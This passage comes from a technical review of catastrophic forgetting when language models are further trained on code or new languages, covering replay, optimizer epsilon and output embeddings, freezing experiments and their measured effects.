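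More code increases forgetting, but slowly. Training on ten times as many tokens multiplies the first term by 10^0.33, or about 2.1. Making the model ten times as large divides it by about 4.1. Replay has the same effect in the formula as enlarging the model. With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is about 16, so the model forgets as little as one 16 times as large would without replay.

The next table applies the formula to 30 million tokens of code.

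| Parameters | No replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 334 million | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Because of the constant E, predicted forgetting never falls below 0.05 nats, even if the model trains on more of the original text. Bethune and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which they raised again for the new phase and held constant, undoing some of the benefit of the earlier decay. This part of the forgetting isn't due to code, and a comparison with a control model would exclude it.

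They fitted the law to models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, datasets of 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and replay shares from 0 to 5%. The models trained repeatedly on the same new data until their held-out loss on it stopped improving. A code phase of several hundred billion tokens is far outside this range.

For GitHub, the average error was 0.51% of the total text loss. On a loss of 3 nats, that is about 0.015 nats, a quarter of the 0.06 nats that the law predicts for the largest model with 1% replay. When the researchers fitted the law only to the smaller models and datasets to predict the larger ones, the average error across domains was at most 0.83%.

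The effect of model size is also uncertain. Every model had 100 tokens of pretraining per parameter, so larger models had also seen more text. The learning rate in the new phase was one-thirtieth of the pretraining peak, which was 10⁻³ for the three smaller models and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the two larger ones. Some of the benefit attributed to size in the formula may therefore come from lower learning rates.

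Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% replay as a rule of thumb, which seems reasonable for short runs on small datasets. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained on German for much longer, and 1% replay still left 0.66 nats of forgetting, so a long code phase probably needs more than 1%.

### Replay without the original data

When the original training data is private, the model itself offers a substitute, because a language model can generate text resembling what it was trained on. Marek and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model, sample text from it, and train the new model on

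L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

where λ controls how strongly the replay counts. The replay loss can be ordinary next-token loss on the samples, or the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions. The two are closely related. Let P be the original model and Q the one in training. For whole texts x sampled from P,

KL(P‖Q) = E[ln P(x) − ln Q(x)] = E[ln P(x)] + E[−ln Q(x)]

where E[...] is the average over the samples. The frozen model doesn't change, so E[ln P(x)] is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. What remains, E[−ln Q(x)], is the expected next-token loss of the new model, added up over the text. Training on samples from the original model therefore pulls the new one towards the original's predictions, even though the training program never compares the two directly.

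Training on samples from the original model gives a noisier gradient than a KL penalty does. If the original model gives "ice" a probability of 1/8 at some position, a sample will contain "ice" there one time in eight. Just after training begins, the new model still gives "ice" the same probability, so the gradient of the next-token loss pushes the score for "ice" up by 7/8 when the word appears and down by 1/8 when it doesn't. These pushes average out to zero, but any single sample still moves the model. The KL penalty uses all the original probabilities at once, so its gradient at this point is exactly zero.

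Marek and colleagues first tried self-generated replay on a model of 2 million parameters that learned four tasks in turn, including adding three-digit numbers and sorting digits. Without replay, the model's accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed, but it forgot nothing when it generated samples before each new task and replayed them during training.

They then pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and trained it repeatedly on 10 million tokens of mathematics, with λ set to 10. With ordinary training, the model learned the mathematics well but got worse at web text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or generated. Training with next-token loss on replay text was only slightly worse.

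The generated text needs the right opening. For their own models, Marek and colleagues began each sample with a label for the corpus it should resemble. Without the label, the model would also have had to guess which corpus a text came from, which would have raised its measured loss on the earlier text even if it had forgotten nothing.

Their final experiment comes closest to a real code phase. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-following model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document. It produced text much like ordinary pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. As an alternative source of replay text, they used public training data from another model, OLMo 3.

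Training on Verilog alone lowered accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, which served as the measure of forgetting. The KL penalty prevented almost all of this drop with either kind of replay text. Replaying the OLMo data with next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay.

This is probably because next-token loss on someone else's data trains the model to imitate that data, which in effect adds a second new domain. The KL penalty only trains the model to keep its original predictions on whatever text it receives, so the choice of text matters less.

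Substitute data can also reduce forgetting. When Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron data to Qwen3.5-9B with ordinary next-token loss, using a selection method described below, the model's performance on general tasks fell 60% less after training on legal text than it did without replay.

### What replay costs

With a fixed number of training tokens, replay replaces new data. If replay makes up 25% of a 200-billion-token phase, 50 billion fewer tokens are available for code. Training on the full 200 billion tokens of code while keeping replay at 25% of the total requires a third more training.

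Self-generated replay takes extra compute to sample the text, and a KL penalty needs the frozen model's predictions on every replayed passage. Marek and colleagues limited this extra compute by making their replay batches a quarter the size of the batches of new text. Replay can also save time. In their English-Spanish experiments, it let the model train at a high learning rate without much forgetting, so the model reached the target loss in far fewer steps.

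The replay text also needs enough variety. Bethune and colleagues trained their smallest model on scientific papers with 1% replay and limited the supply of replay text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A small supply was enough for short runs, but in longer runs the model saw the same passages so often that it began to memorise them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

Replaying a fixed share of old text also uses some tokens on text that the model isn't forgetting. Thede and colleagues' method, Replay on Demand, scores possible training examples during training. An old example's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model, which is how much the model has forgotten it. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a specialist model already trained on the new domain, which is roughly how much remains to be learned. Each batch consists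 of the highest-scoring examples, old or new. At first, the model has forgotten nothing, so almost every example is new. The share of replay then grows as the model forgets.

For a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on German, the method settled on 24% replay overall. The model forgot roughly as little as it did with a fixed 32%, and learned German better. The method also protected different categories of text more evenly. A category that lost 1 nat more than another without replay still lost about 0.78 nats more with the fixed 32%, but only 0.39 nats more with this method.

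This uses fewer replay tokens, but it may not reduce computing. The developer must first train the specialist until it stops improving, and each step of the main run scores twice as many examples as it uses. For a single code phase, trying two or three fixed shares in small trial runs may take less computing. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend such trials because the differences between shares appear very early in training.

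## Which parts of the network carry the forgetting?

Lower learning rates, flatter starting points and replay all act on the whole network. If a small group of parameters caused most of the forgetting, a developer could protect that group and leave the rest free to learn code. The best candidate so far is the output embeddings of words that rarely appear in the new corpus. They account for roughly a third to a half of the forgetting when a model trains on Korean. The backbone also accounts for a large share, and it matters more than the output embeddings when the new data use familiar vocabulary.

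### Movement and cause

One way to look for forgetting is to compare a model before and after training and see what changed most. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) places forgetting in early attention layers and in middle and later feed-forward layers, mainly because attention patterns, weights and hidden states changed a lot there. But large changes can be harmless. By the curvature formula in the previous section, F ≈ ½|Δ|²κ, a group of parameters that moves 10 units where the curvature is 0.002 adds 0.1 nats to the text loss, while a group that moves only 1 unit where the curvature is 0.6 adds 0.3 nats.

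To find the cause, researchers have to prevent the movement and see whether the loss still rises. Han and colleagues hold one group of parameters at its pretrained values, train everything else as usual, and define the group's causal share as

C = 1 − F_frozen / F

where F is the forgetting in an ordinary run and F_frozen the forgetting with that group frozen. If freezing a group lowers forgetting from 0.40 to 0.28 nats, its causal share is 30%.

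Causal shares don't have to add up to 100%, because the other parameters train differently when one group is frozen. If either of two groups could cause the same forgetting alone, freezing only one might prevent none of it, and each would have a share of zero. If the forgetting required both groups, each would have a share of 100%. A share also means little without knowing how freezing the group affects learning, since freezing the entire model would prevent all forgetting but also all learning.

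### How absent words lose their scores

The proposed mechanism begins with the softmax. Let w_t be the output embedding of token t, h the final hidden state and z_t = h · w_t the token's score. If y is the correct next token, the loss at that position is

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_t)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The derivative of the second term with respect to z_t is p_t, the probability the model gave to t. The first term contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for any other. Multiplying by h gives the row gradients stated in the first section, (p_t − 1)h for the correct token and p_t h for every other token.

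A token t that is absent from the new corpus is never the correct next token, so the gradient for its row of the output matrix is p_t h at every position, where p_t is the probability the model gives the token and h is the final hidden state. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the row by −ηp_t h, which lowers the token's score at that position by ηp_t|h|². In another context, with final hidden state h′, the score changes by −ηp_t(h · h′), so it also falls there if h and h′ point in broadly similar directions.

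Hidden states seem to be similar enough for these pushes to add up. Han and colleagues averaged the final hidden states over a new corpus before training and predicted that the absent rows would move in the opposite direction to that average. The cosine between the predicted direction and the main direction of movement was 0.40 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean and 0.65 for Pythia-1.4B on mathematics, whereas random directions would give about 0.03 and 0.02. Both results still fell short of the 0.7 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

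With plain gradient descent, these pushes would be tiny, because a model gives very little probability to most words in the middle of a Python function. Adam removes much of this protection. For each parameter θ, it keeps a running average m̂ of the gradient and a running average v̂ of the squared gradient. AdamW, the version used here, then changes the parameter by

Δθ = −η [ m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λθ ]

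The term λθ is weight decay. Turning it off made little difference to forgetting, so the first term matters more. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. If the gradient has the same value g at every step, then m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, and the size of the step is

η |g| / (|g| + ε)

When |g| is much larger than ε, the step size is almost exactly η, even if the gradient is small. Gradients that keep changing sign produce smaller steps because they largely cancel in m̂ but not in v̂.

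Suppose, for example, that the learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and that the gradient stays constant at 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a parameter in an absent token's row and at 2 × 10⁻⁵ for one in a frequent token's row. A constant gradient is less realistic for the frequent token.

| Parameter | Gradient | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step with ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent token | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
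| Frequent token | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The frequent token's gradient is 400 times the absent token's, but with the usual ε their parameters get nearly equal updates. Over 1,000 steps, the absent token's parameter moves 0.025. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces that to 0.000015, while the frequent token's parameter still gets a sixth of its normal update.

These sizes are realistic. In six models trained on Korean, the median √v̂ was between 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸ in the output embeddings and between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ in the backbone. The smallest gradients were also the most consistent. Over 120 steps, the net movement of parameters with the smallest √v̂ was 67% to 90% of the total distance they travelled, compared with 25% to 43% for those with the largest. This measurement supports the account of Adam, but it covered whole models, so it does not show that the output embeddings behave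 differently from other parameters with equally small gradients.

Input embeddings avoid the problem because a row receives a gradient only when its token occurs. In models with separate input and output matrices, between 35% and 51% of the input embedding parameters received no gradient during the Korean training, while every output embedding parameter received one.

### Counting the missing vocabulary

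If this mechanism matters, a corpus should cause more forgetting when it lacks more of the words that earlier text uses. Han and colleagues call the measure from the first section vocabulary deficiency. It is the share of positions in held-out text from other domains where the new corpus rarely or never uses the correct token. Computing it requires a tokenizer and the two sets of text, but no training.

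Vocabulary deficiency is lowest for mathematics, higher for code and highest for Korean with both Pythia's and Qwen's tokenizers. Forgetting followed the same order in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Differences in learning rate weaken this evidence, especially for Qwen. Its deficiency is almost the same for mathematics (50.6%) and code (52.5%), yet it forgot seven times as much after training on code, for which the learning rate was three times as high. The Pythia-410M results are more convincing. That model was trained on mathematics and code at the same rate, and when it was trained on code at the rate used for Korean, it still forgot only half as much as it did after Korean.

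Vocabulary deficiency is less useful for comparing different models. Across ten combinations of model and corpus, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 the researchers had set. It can help a developer judge which of two corpora is riskier for a particular model, but it can't predict the loss in nats.

### Freezing one group at a time

The causal shares come from training on Korean, without replay, and may differ for code. Han and colleagues sorted the parameters of the output embeddings, input embeddings and backbone into bands by √v̂ and froze one band of one component at a time. The lowest band, below 10⁻⁶, contained 74% to 86% of the output embedding parameters but at most 1.4% of the backbone parameters. For a fairer comparison, they also froze equal numbers of parameters in the input embeddings and the backbone, starting with those that had the smallest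 √v̂.

The first four result columns in the table show causal shares in percent. The fourth covers backbone parameters with √v̂ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and the last column shows the percentage of Korean learning lost by freezing those parameters.

| Model | Output embeddings, lowest band | Input embeddings, equal number | Backbone, equal number | Backbone, high band | Learning lost, high band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
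| Pythia-410M | 31.4 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 43.8 | 23.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 57.0 | 13.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 | −1.0 | 4.4 | 25.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 | shared with output | 12.3 | 26.8 | 36.3 |

Freezing the lowest band of the output embeddings removed about a third of the forgetting in four models and half in Qwen, without reducing learning in any of them. Freezing the same number of input embedding parameters did almost nothing, which fits the mechanism.

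However, the high band of the backbone had a larger causal share than the output embeddings in three of the five models. It is also much bigger, with about 270 million parameters in Pythia-410M, compared with 39 million in the frozen part of the output embeddings. So the output embeddings account for a lot of forgetting for their size, and a developer can avoid that forgetting without giving up learning. The results don't show that most of the forgetting occurs in the output embeddings.

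The share of forgetting that each part causes also depends on the learning rate. At 10⁻⁴, freezing TinyLlama's whole output matrix removed 47% of the forgetting and reduced learning by less than 2%. At ten times that rate, with the matrix still frozen, the loss on earlier text rose by 5.13 nats and the model got worse at Korean too. Pythia-160M forgot more than 3 nats at the rate chosen for it, and freezing the lowest output band did not help. At a much lower rate, the same band caused 69% of the forgetting.

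In a Qwen experiment with 1% replay, the choice of which output rows to freeze made little difference to retention. Freezing a random 96.6% of the rows removed 66% of the forgetting, and freezing the same number of rows for the rarest tokens removed 68%. But freezing random rows reduced learning by 4.4%, while freezing those for the rarest tokens reduced it by only 0.2%, because it left the rows for tokens common in Korean free to change.

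### Raising epsilon while training on code

Freezing a fixed number of rows requires a list of rare tokens. Han and colleagues found a simpler protection in raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. They tested this on both code and Korean. The models trained on 40 million tokens unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Model | Learning rate | Forgetting with raised ε, nats | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
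|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.029 | 115% | −0.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.036 | 56% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.194 | 40% | −0.9% |
| Pythia-410M, 400 million tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.556 | 56% | +10.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.039 | 53% | +4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.049 | 73% | +18.4% |

The change removed between 40% and 73% of the forgetting in five of the six runs. In the sixth, Pythia-160M ended up slightly better at the earlier text than before it trained on code. Learning never fell by more than 1%, and in Qwen it rose considerably. This is a large effect for a change to one optimizer setting that needs no earlier data and no extra computation.

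The long run is the most relevant to a real code phase. Even with the protection, it showed 0.556 nats of forgetting, which raises perplexity by 74%. The output embeddings therefore matter for code too, but something else also causes substantial forgetting. Nobody has yet repeated the freezing grid on code to measure how much of the remainder comes from attention and how much from the feed-forward layers.

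Two other ways of restraining the rare rows gave similar results on Korean. One froze every row whose token occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and the other updated a row only when its token appeared in the current batch. In five models, the reductions from the three methods differed by at most 6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from restraining those rows rather than from another effect of ε.

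### Repairs after training

In three models trained on Korean, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the squared movement of the absent rows, compared with only 3% to 13% for rows of frequent tokens. Since the absent rows drift in much the same direction, it seems natural to train first and undo the drift later.

Han and colleagues subtracted different fractions of this shared movement from the trained rows. The best fraction reversed 0.7% of the forgetting in OLMo-2-1B, 2.5% in Qwen and 4.6% in Pythia-1.4B. Subtracting all of it barely changed the forgetting but erased between 8% and 134% of the Korean learning. A loss above 100% means the edited model predicted Korean worse than the original model had.

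When they kept the shared movement and removed the rest, forgetting became 1.6 to 2.4 times as large, while learning hardly changed. They conclude that the rest compensates for the shared movement and that editing either one upsets the balance. The measurements fit this explanation, but it is unclear why training on Korean alone would produce compensation that helps with English.

In Qwen, with 1% replay, completely restoring the absent rows increased forgetting by 12% early in training and by 69% at the end. Freezing rare rows from the start, by contrast, had removed about two-thirds of the forgetting. The remaining parameters had evidently adapted to the moved rows, so the old values no longer fitted. Moving all the parameters together back toward their original values worked better. Going 5% of the way back reversed 11% of the forgetting and lost 1% of the learning, while going halfway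 reversed 81% of the forgetting and lost 30% of the learning.

A more selective repair can work in the backbone. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained OLMo 2 1B on documents about invented people and tested it on 422 older facts. Accuracy on the older facts fell from 87% to 28% within 80 steps. The researchers then removed the largest rank-one component of the change that training had made to each of the backbone's 112 attention and feed-forward matrices. This component typically held only about 15% of the change's squared size. Accuracy rose to 77%, even though the embeddings stayed as training had left them. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

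The edit also kept the loss on a small sample of ordinary text close to its original value, while training without the edit raised it. After 400 steps, the edit raised accuracy on old facts from 38% to 70% but lowered accuracy on new ones from 90% to 40%.

Palit and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity of the new facts. The documents all state facts in much the same way, and their answers come from a limited part of the vocabulary. Training therefore shifts the hidden states for old and new facts in a common direction that favours the new answers. In a small transformer with feed-forward layers, restoring the feed-forward weights removed 46% of this shift, and restoring the attention weights that write into the hidden state removed 47%. They measured the shift before the output matrix, so the output embeddings could not have contributed.

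This result is consistent with the failed repairs because those edits changed only output rows after training on Korean, while this one changed the backbone after a few hundred steps of training on English facts. Repairing a model trained on code might require both kinds of edit, since code lacks many English words and gives familiar ones new continuations.

### Familiar vocabulary

To separate the effects of vocabulary and training format, Han and colleagues trained models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, and on KoAlpaca, a Korean counterpart. The table shows the percentage of forgetting removed, with the percentage change in learning in brackets.

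| Model and language | Freeze attention | Freeze feed-forward layers | Freeze output embeddings | Raise ε for output embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, English | 16.0 (−1.0) | 27.9 (−5.8) | 2.7 (−1.2) | 14.6 (−0.1) |
| Pythia-1.4B, English | 7.0 (−0.5) | 39.7 (−3.7) | 0.3 (+0.1) | 5.6 (−0.3) |
| Pythia-410M, Korean | 42.7 (−0.7) | 8.2 (−23.1) | −3.7 (+3.0) | 29.8 (+6.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B, Korean | 30.2 (+0.4) | 47.8 (−16.3) | −1.6 (+0.5) | 33.1 (+0.9) |

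On the English instructions, the feed-forward layers had the largest causal share in both models, and the output embeddings had almost none. Qwen showed the same pattern, with 45% for the feed-forward layers and 12% for its shared embeddings. Protecting the backbone by raising ε there removed about a third of the forgetting in both Qwen and Pythia-1.4B, but it reduced learning by 6.7% in Pythia and hardly at all in Qwen.

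The Korean results are harder to interpret. Raising ε for the output embeddings removed about 30% of the forgetting, but completely freezing them removed none. Han and colleagues suggest that a complete freeze also prevents helpful adjustments in the rows of frequent tokens. Freezing attention reduced forgetting at least as much as raising ε did, and it reduced learning very little. Han and colleagues leave open whether attention causes forgetting of its own or freezing it only changes how the output embeddings train. Only Pythia-410M was trained with the same learning rate for both languages, so its results give the fairest comparison.

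### Why other studies point elsewhere

Studies of other kinds of network have found forgetting in different places, often because the output layer could not have caused it. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on five categories of photographs and then on five others. Afterwards, they reset some layers to their values from before the second task. Resetting the upper layers restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the same number of lower layers.

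Each task had its own output layer, so training on the second task left the first one's output layer unchanged. In another experiment, the tasks shared an output layer and the same categories, and only the examples changed. "Medium mammals", for instance, went from foxes and porcupines to possums and raccoons. Every category still appeared in the new data, whereas English words are missing from Korean text. Ramasesh and colleagues also used gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't enlarge small gradients as Adam does. Their result could still hold inside a language model's backbone, because the Korean grid divided the backbone by gradient size rather than depth.

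Models that answer questions about images give stronger evidence that the feed-forward layers carry the forgetting. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained such a model on five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the average score on eight general benchmarks fell by 15.7 points. When they trained only attention, it fell by 0.6 points, though the model also learned less, gaining 24.9 points on the new skills instead of 31.1.

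The output embeddings stayed fixed here too, but the feed-forward layers still changed which words the model favoured. After training on counting, the model gave more probability to numbers when describing ordinary pictures, and this bias rose and fell closely with the forgetting. Freezing only the last matrix in each feed-forward layer, which writes the layer's result back into the hidden state, reduced the fall on the general benchmarks from 15.7 to 2.1 points, with almost no loss of learning. Some of the apparent forgetting was probably a change in how the model answered, so text loss might rank the parts of the network differently.

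Training only one component shows how much forgetting it can cause by itself, while freezing only that component shows how much forgetting the model avoids when it can't change. Gu and Feng (2020), in *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, ran both tests on translation models that moved from news to law, medicine or speech. Training only the feed-forward layers taught the models the new domain but also caused considerable forgetting. Freezing those layers made little difference, presumably because other parts of the network changed instead.

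Freezing the output layer reduced forgetting without making translations in the new domain worse, which agrees with the Korean results. Gu and Feng also found that the parameters most important for translation changed the most, and concluded that these changes caused the forgetting, but they didn't test this by freezing those parameters. They also didn't separate the rows of the output layer by how often their words occurred, so their experiment can't show whether absent words were responsible.

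## Does freezing the lower layers protect earlier text?

If the lower layers stay frozen during training on code, they process every English sentence as before. The model's predictions can still get worse, because the layers above may use their output differently. In published experiments, freezing lower layers has improved accuracy on some earlier tasks but has done little to reduce forgetting measured as loss.

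### What stays fixed

Let E be the input embeddings and f₁ to f_L the layers. For a text x, the hidden states after layer k are

h_k(x) = f_k(… f₂(f₁(E(x))) …)

If training changes neither E nor the first k layers, h_k(x) stays the same at every position of every text, so training erases nothing up to layer k. This holds for any learning rate, amount of code or programming language. Restoring a saved copy of the old upper layers and output embeddings would recover the original model.

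The input embeddings have to be frozen too, because otherwise the first layer receives different vectors. In a model that uses one matrix for input and output, this also freezes the output embeddings. Any benefit might then come from the output side, where part of the forgetting occurs, rather than from the lower layers.

The loss also depends on the layers above k and on the output embeddings. A two-layer network shows how the loss can rise. Suppose the network has to choose between "home" and "None" as the next token. Its input is (1, 0) for an English passage ending in "return" and (0, 1) for a line of Python ending in "return". The lower layer multiplies the input by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the English passage becomes (2, 1) and the Python line becomes (1, 2). The upper layer takes the dot product of this result with a vector v to get s, the score of "home" minus the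 score of "None". The probability of "home" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

At first v is (1, 0). The network gives "home" a probability of 88% after the English passage, where it is correct, and 73% after the Python line, where it is wrong. One gradient step on the Python line, with a learning rate of 0.5, changes v to (0.634, −0.731).

| | Before | After, lower layer frozen | After, both layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
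| English loss, nats | 0.127 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Python loss, nats | 1.313 | 0.363 | 0.298 |

The hidden state for the English passage is still (2, 1), but its loss has risen by 0.33 nats. The two inputs don't overlap (their dot product is zero), but the lower layer gives them overlapping hidden states, and freezing that layer preserves the overlap.

In this example, freezing the lower layer makes learning worse and doesn't reduce forgetting, partly because the inputs don't overlap, so training the lower layer on Python changes only how it processes Python. Real code and English share many tokens, so training the lower layers on code would usually change the hidden states for English too. How much freezing helps depends on how much of the forgetting comes from those changes.

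### Gains in accuracy

The usual argument for freezing is that lower layers represent general features of text, which code can reuse, while upper layers do more specialised work. Zheng and colleagues add a mathematical argument based on a simplified network of L linear layers, each of which adds its result to its input. If every weight matrix has a norm of at most δ and training changes it by at most ε, the final output moves by at most

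Lε(1 + δ)^(L−1) |X⁰|

where |X⁰| is the size of the input. Each layer contributes equally to this limit, so freezing a quarter of the layers lowers it by a quarter. But freezing upper layers would lower it just as much. The preference for lower layers rests on measurements of weight changes, which showed the lower layers and input embeddings moving in new directions as the model learned about new people.

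Freezing did help in the biography experiment described earlier. After the model trained on the new people, its accuracy on the original ones was 11%. With the input embeddings and the lowest eight layers frozen, it was 40%. Freezing seven layers and stopping once accuracy on the new people passed 99% raised it to 44%. None of four other methods got above 23% while keeping accuracy on the new people above 99%, but replaying 20% of the old data reached 77%.

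The best number of layers to freeze varied with the task. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better except in the first row.

| Test | No freezing | Best result with freezing | Six layers frozen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 99.8 | 1.2 (six layers) | 1.2 |
| Average over eight instruction tasks | 47.4 | 53.2 (three layers) | 51.9 |
| Accuracy on edited facts | 62.5 | 70.9 (one layer, after the first task) | 51.5 |
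| Recall of answers about new concepts | 36.0 | 42.2 (two layers, after the first task) | 30.3 |

Freezing six layers helped when the new tasks resembled what the model could already do, but hurt when the model had to learn many new facts. In those cases, Zheng and colleagues recommend freezing only one or two layers, and only after the first task. Long training on code is probably closer to learning new facts.

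### Mathematics and code at two learning rates

Zheng and colleagues also trained three instruction-following models for one pass through a set of either mathematics or programming problems. Here they froze only the lowest layer and the input embeddings. The table shows the average score on five general tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and common sense.

| Model and training data | Untouched | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶, frozen |
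|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 68.89 | 22.66 | 64.15 | 66.11 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 68.89 | 68.69 | 71.47 | 71.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.15 | – | 72.55 | 73.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 72.15 | – | 74.18 | 74.51 |
| Ministral-8B, mathematics | 71.97 | – | 57.42 | 63.96 |
| Ministral-8B, code | 71.97 | – | 72.64 | 72.94 |

Two of the paper's averages for untouched models don't match the underlying test scores. The text gives Llama's average as 66.89, but the tables show that its five scores average 68.89. Freezing therefore prevented about 41% of the forgetting from training on mathematics, not the roughly 72% implied by the wrong figure, and the model still lost 2.8 points. The results for code list Ministral's untouched average as 73.75, but its scores average 71.97, so training on code slightly raised its general average instead of lowering it.

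Freezing improved the general average in all six comparisons and had almost no effect on learning. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, it changed the score by less than one problem's worth.

Lowering the learning rate helped far more than freezing the lower layers. For Llama trained on mathematics, the lower rate raised the general average by 41.5 points, and freezing added another 2. For code, the gains were 2.8 and 0.3 points. An even lower rate without freezing might have given the same small improvement, but the researchers didn't try one.

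The code results also provide little evidence about whether freezing protects earlier text, because there was hardly any forgetting to prevent. Llama's average rose only because its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, went from 52.9 to 66.5. On HellaSwag, which is closer to ordinary text prediction, its score fell from 74.2 to 72.8 without freezing and to 73.2 with freezing.

### Little protection on Korean

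Han and colleagues measured loss instead, and found that freezing worsened both forgetting and learning. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean with its lowest six layers frozen. Training without freezing caused 0.137 nats of forgetting. Freezing increased this by 2.5% and reduced Korean learning by 11.4%.

In OLMo-2-1B, trained on 60 million tokens with 1% replay, freezing six layers reduced forgetting by 11.3% but also reduced learning by 10.8%. Penalising movement away from the original weights gave a better trade-off. At one penalty strength, it reduced forgetting in OLMo by 42% and learning by only 3.1%.

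The Qwen run probably didn't test the guarantee described above. Qwen uses one matrix for its input and output embeddings, and in a separate run with 1% replay, freezing that matrix removed 74% of the forgetting. Freezing six layers removed none, so the matrix almost certainly kept training. That would have changed the vectors entering the lowest layer, which could then change the hidden states after layer six. Zheng and colleagues' method would have frozen the shared matrix, and would probably have looked much more successful on this model.

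### Vocabulary, metric or length of training?

Han and colleagues attribute the poor result to English words that don't appear in Korean text, because freezing the lower layers doesn't protect those words' output embeddings. The mathematics and programming problems in Zheng and colleagues' experiments were largely in English, so fewer English words were missing from them.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed about half of Qwen's forgetting on Korean, so vocabulary doesn't explain why freezing six layers failed to reduce the other half. Han and colleagues didn't try freezing the lower layers while training on English instructions. That would be a good test, because the feed-forward layers cause more of the forgetting in that case than the output embeddings do.

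The choice of metric probably explains some of the gains that Zheng and colleagues found. After training on mathematics at the higher rate, Llama scored 8.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would get about half right. The model must often have answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Freezing may have preserved the answer format, which would raise accuracy without improving text prediction. In Ministral, where freezing helped most, the BoolQ score after training on mathematics was 60.6% without freezing and 71.6% with it.

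Length of training is a less likely explanation. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* used the same two sets of problems and reports about 73 million tokens in the programming set and about 103 million in the mathematics set. One pass through either is longer than the 40-million-token Korean run. But the learning rate was a sixth of that in the Korean run, so the models may still have changed less.

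The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they froze different numbers of layers. The general gains after training on mathematics and code came from freezing one layer, while the Korean runs froze six. When Zheng and colleagues froze six layers of Pythia-410M and taught it new concepts, their results also got worse.

Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would train a model on text, freeze its input embeddings and lower layers, train it on code, and measure the loss on held-out text. Han and colleagues froze no layers in their code experiments, and Zheng and colleagues measured only benchmark scores. *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) compares freezing the first ten layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat with freezing the last ten, but its new domain is Traditional Chinese. A test on code should also freeze the lower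 layers in one run and the upper layers in another, because if both helped equally, the benefit would not be specific to the lower layers. It should compare the runs' text loss at the same code loss.

Evidence from encoders gives some reason to doubt that freezing only the lower layers would be enough to protect earlier text. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting fell most when nearly the whole backbone was frozen and only a classifier or small added components were trained. In ordinary fine-tuning, the hidden states diverged most clearly in the deepest layer.

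### New layers in a frozen model

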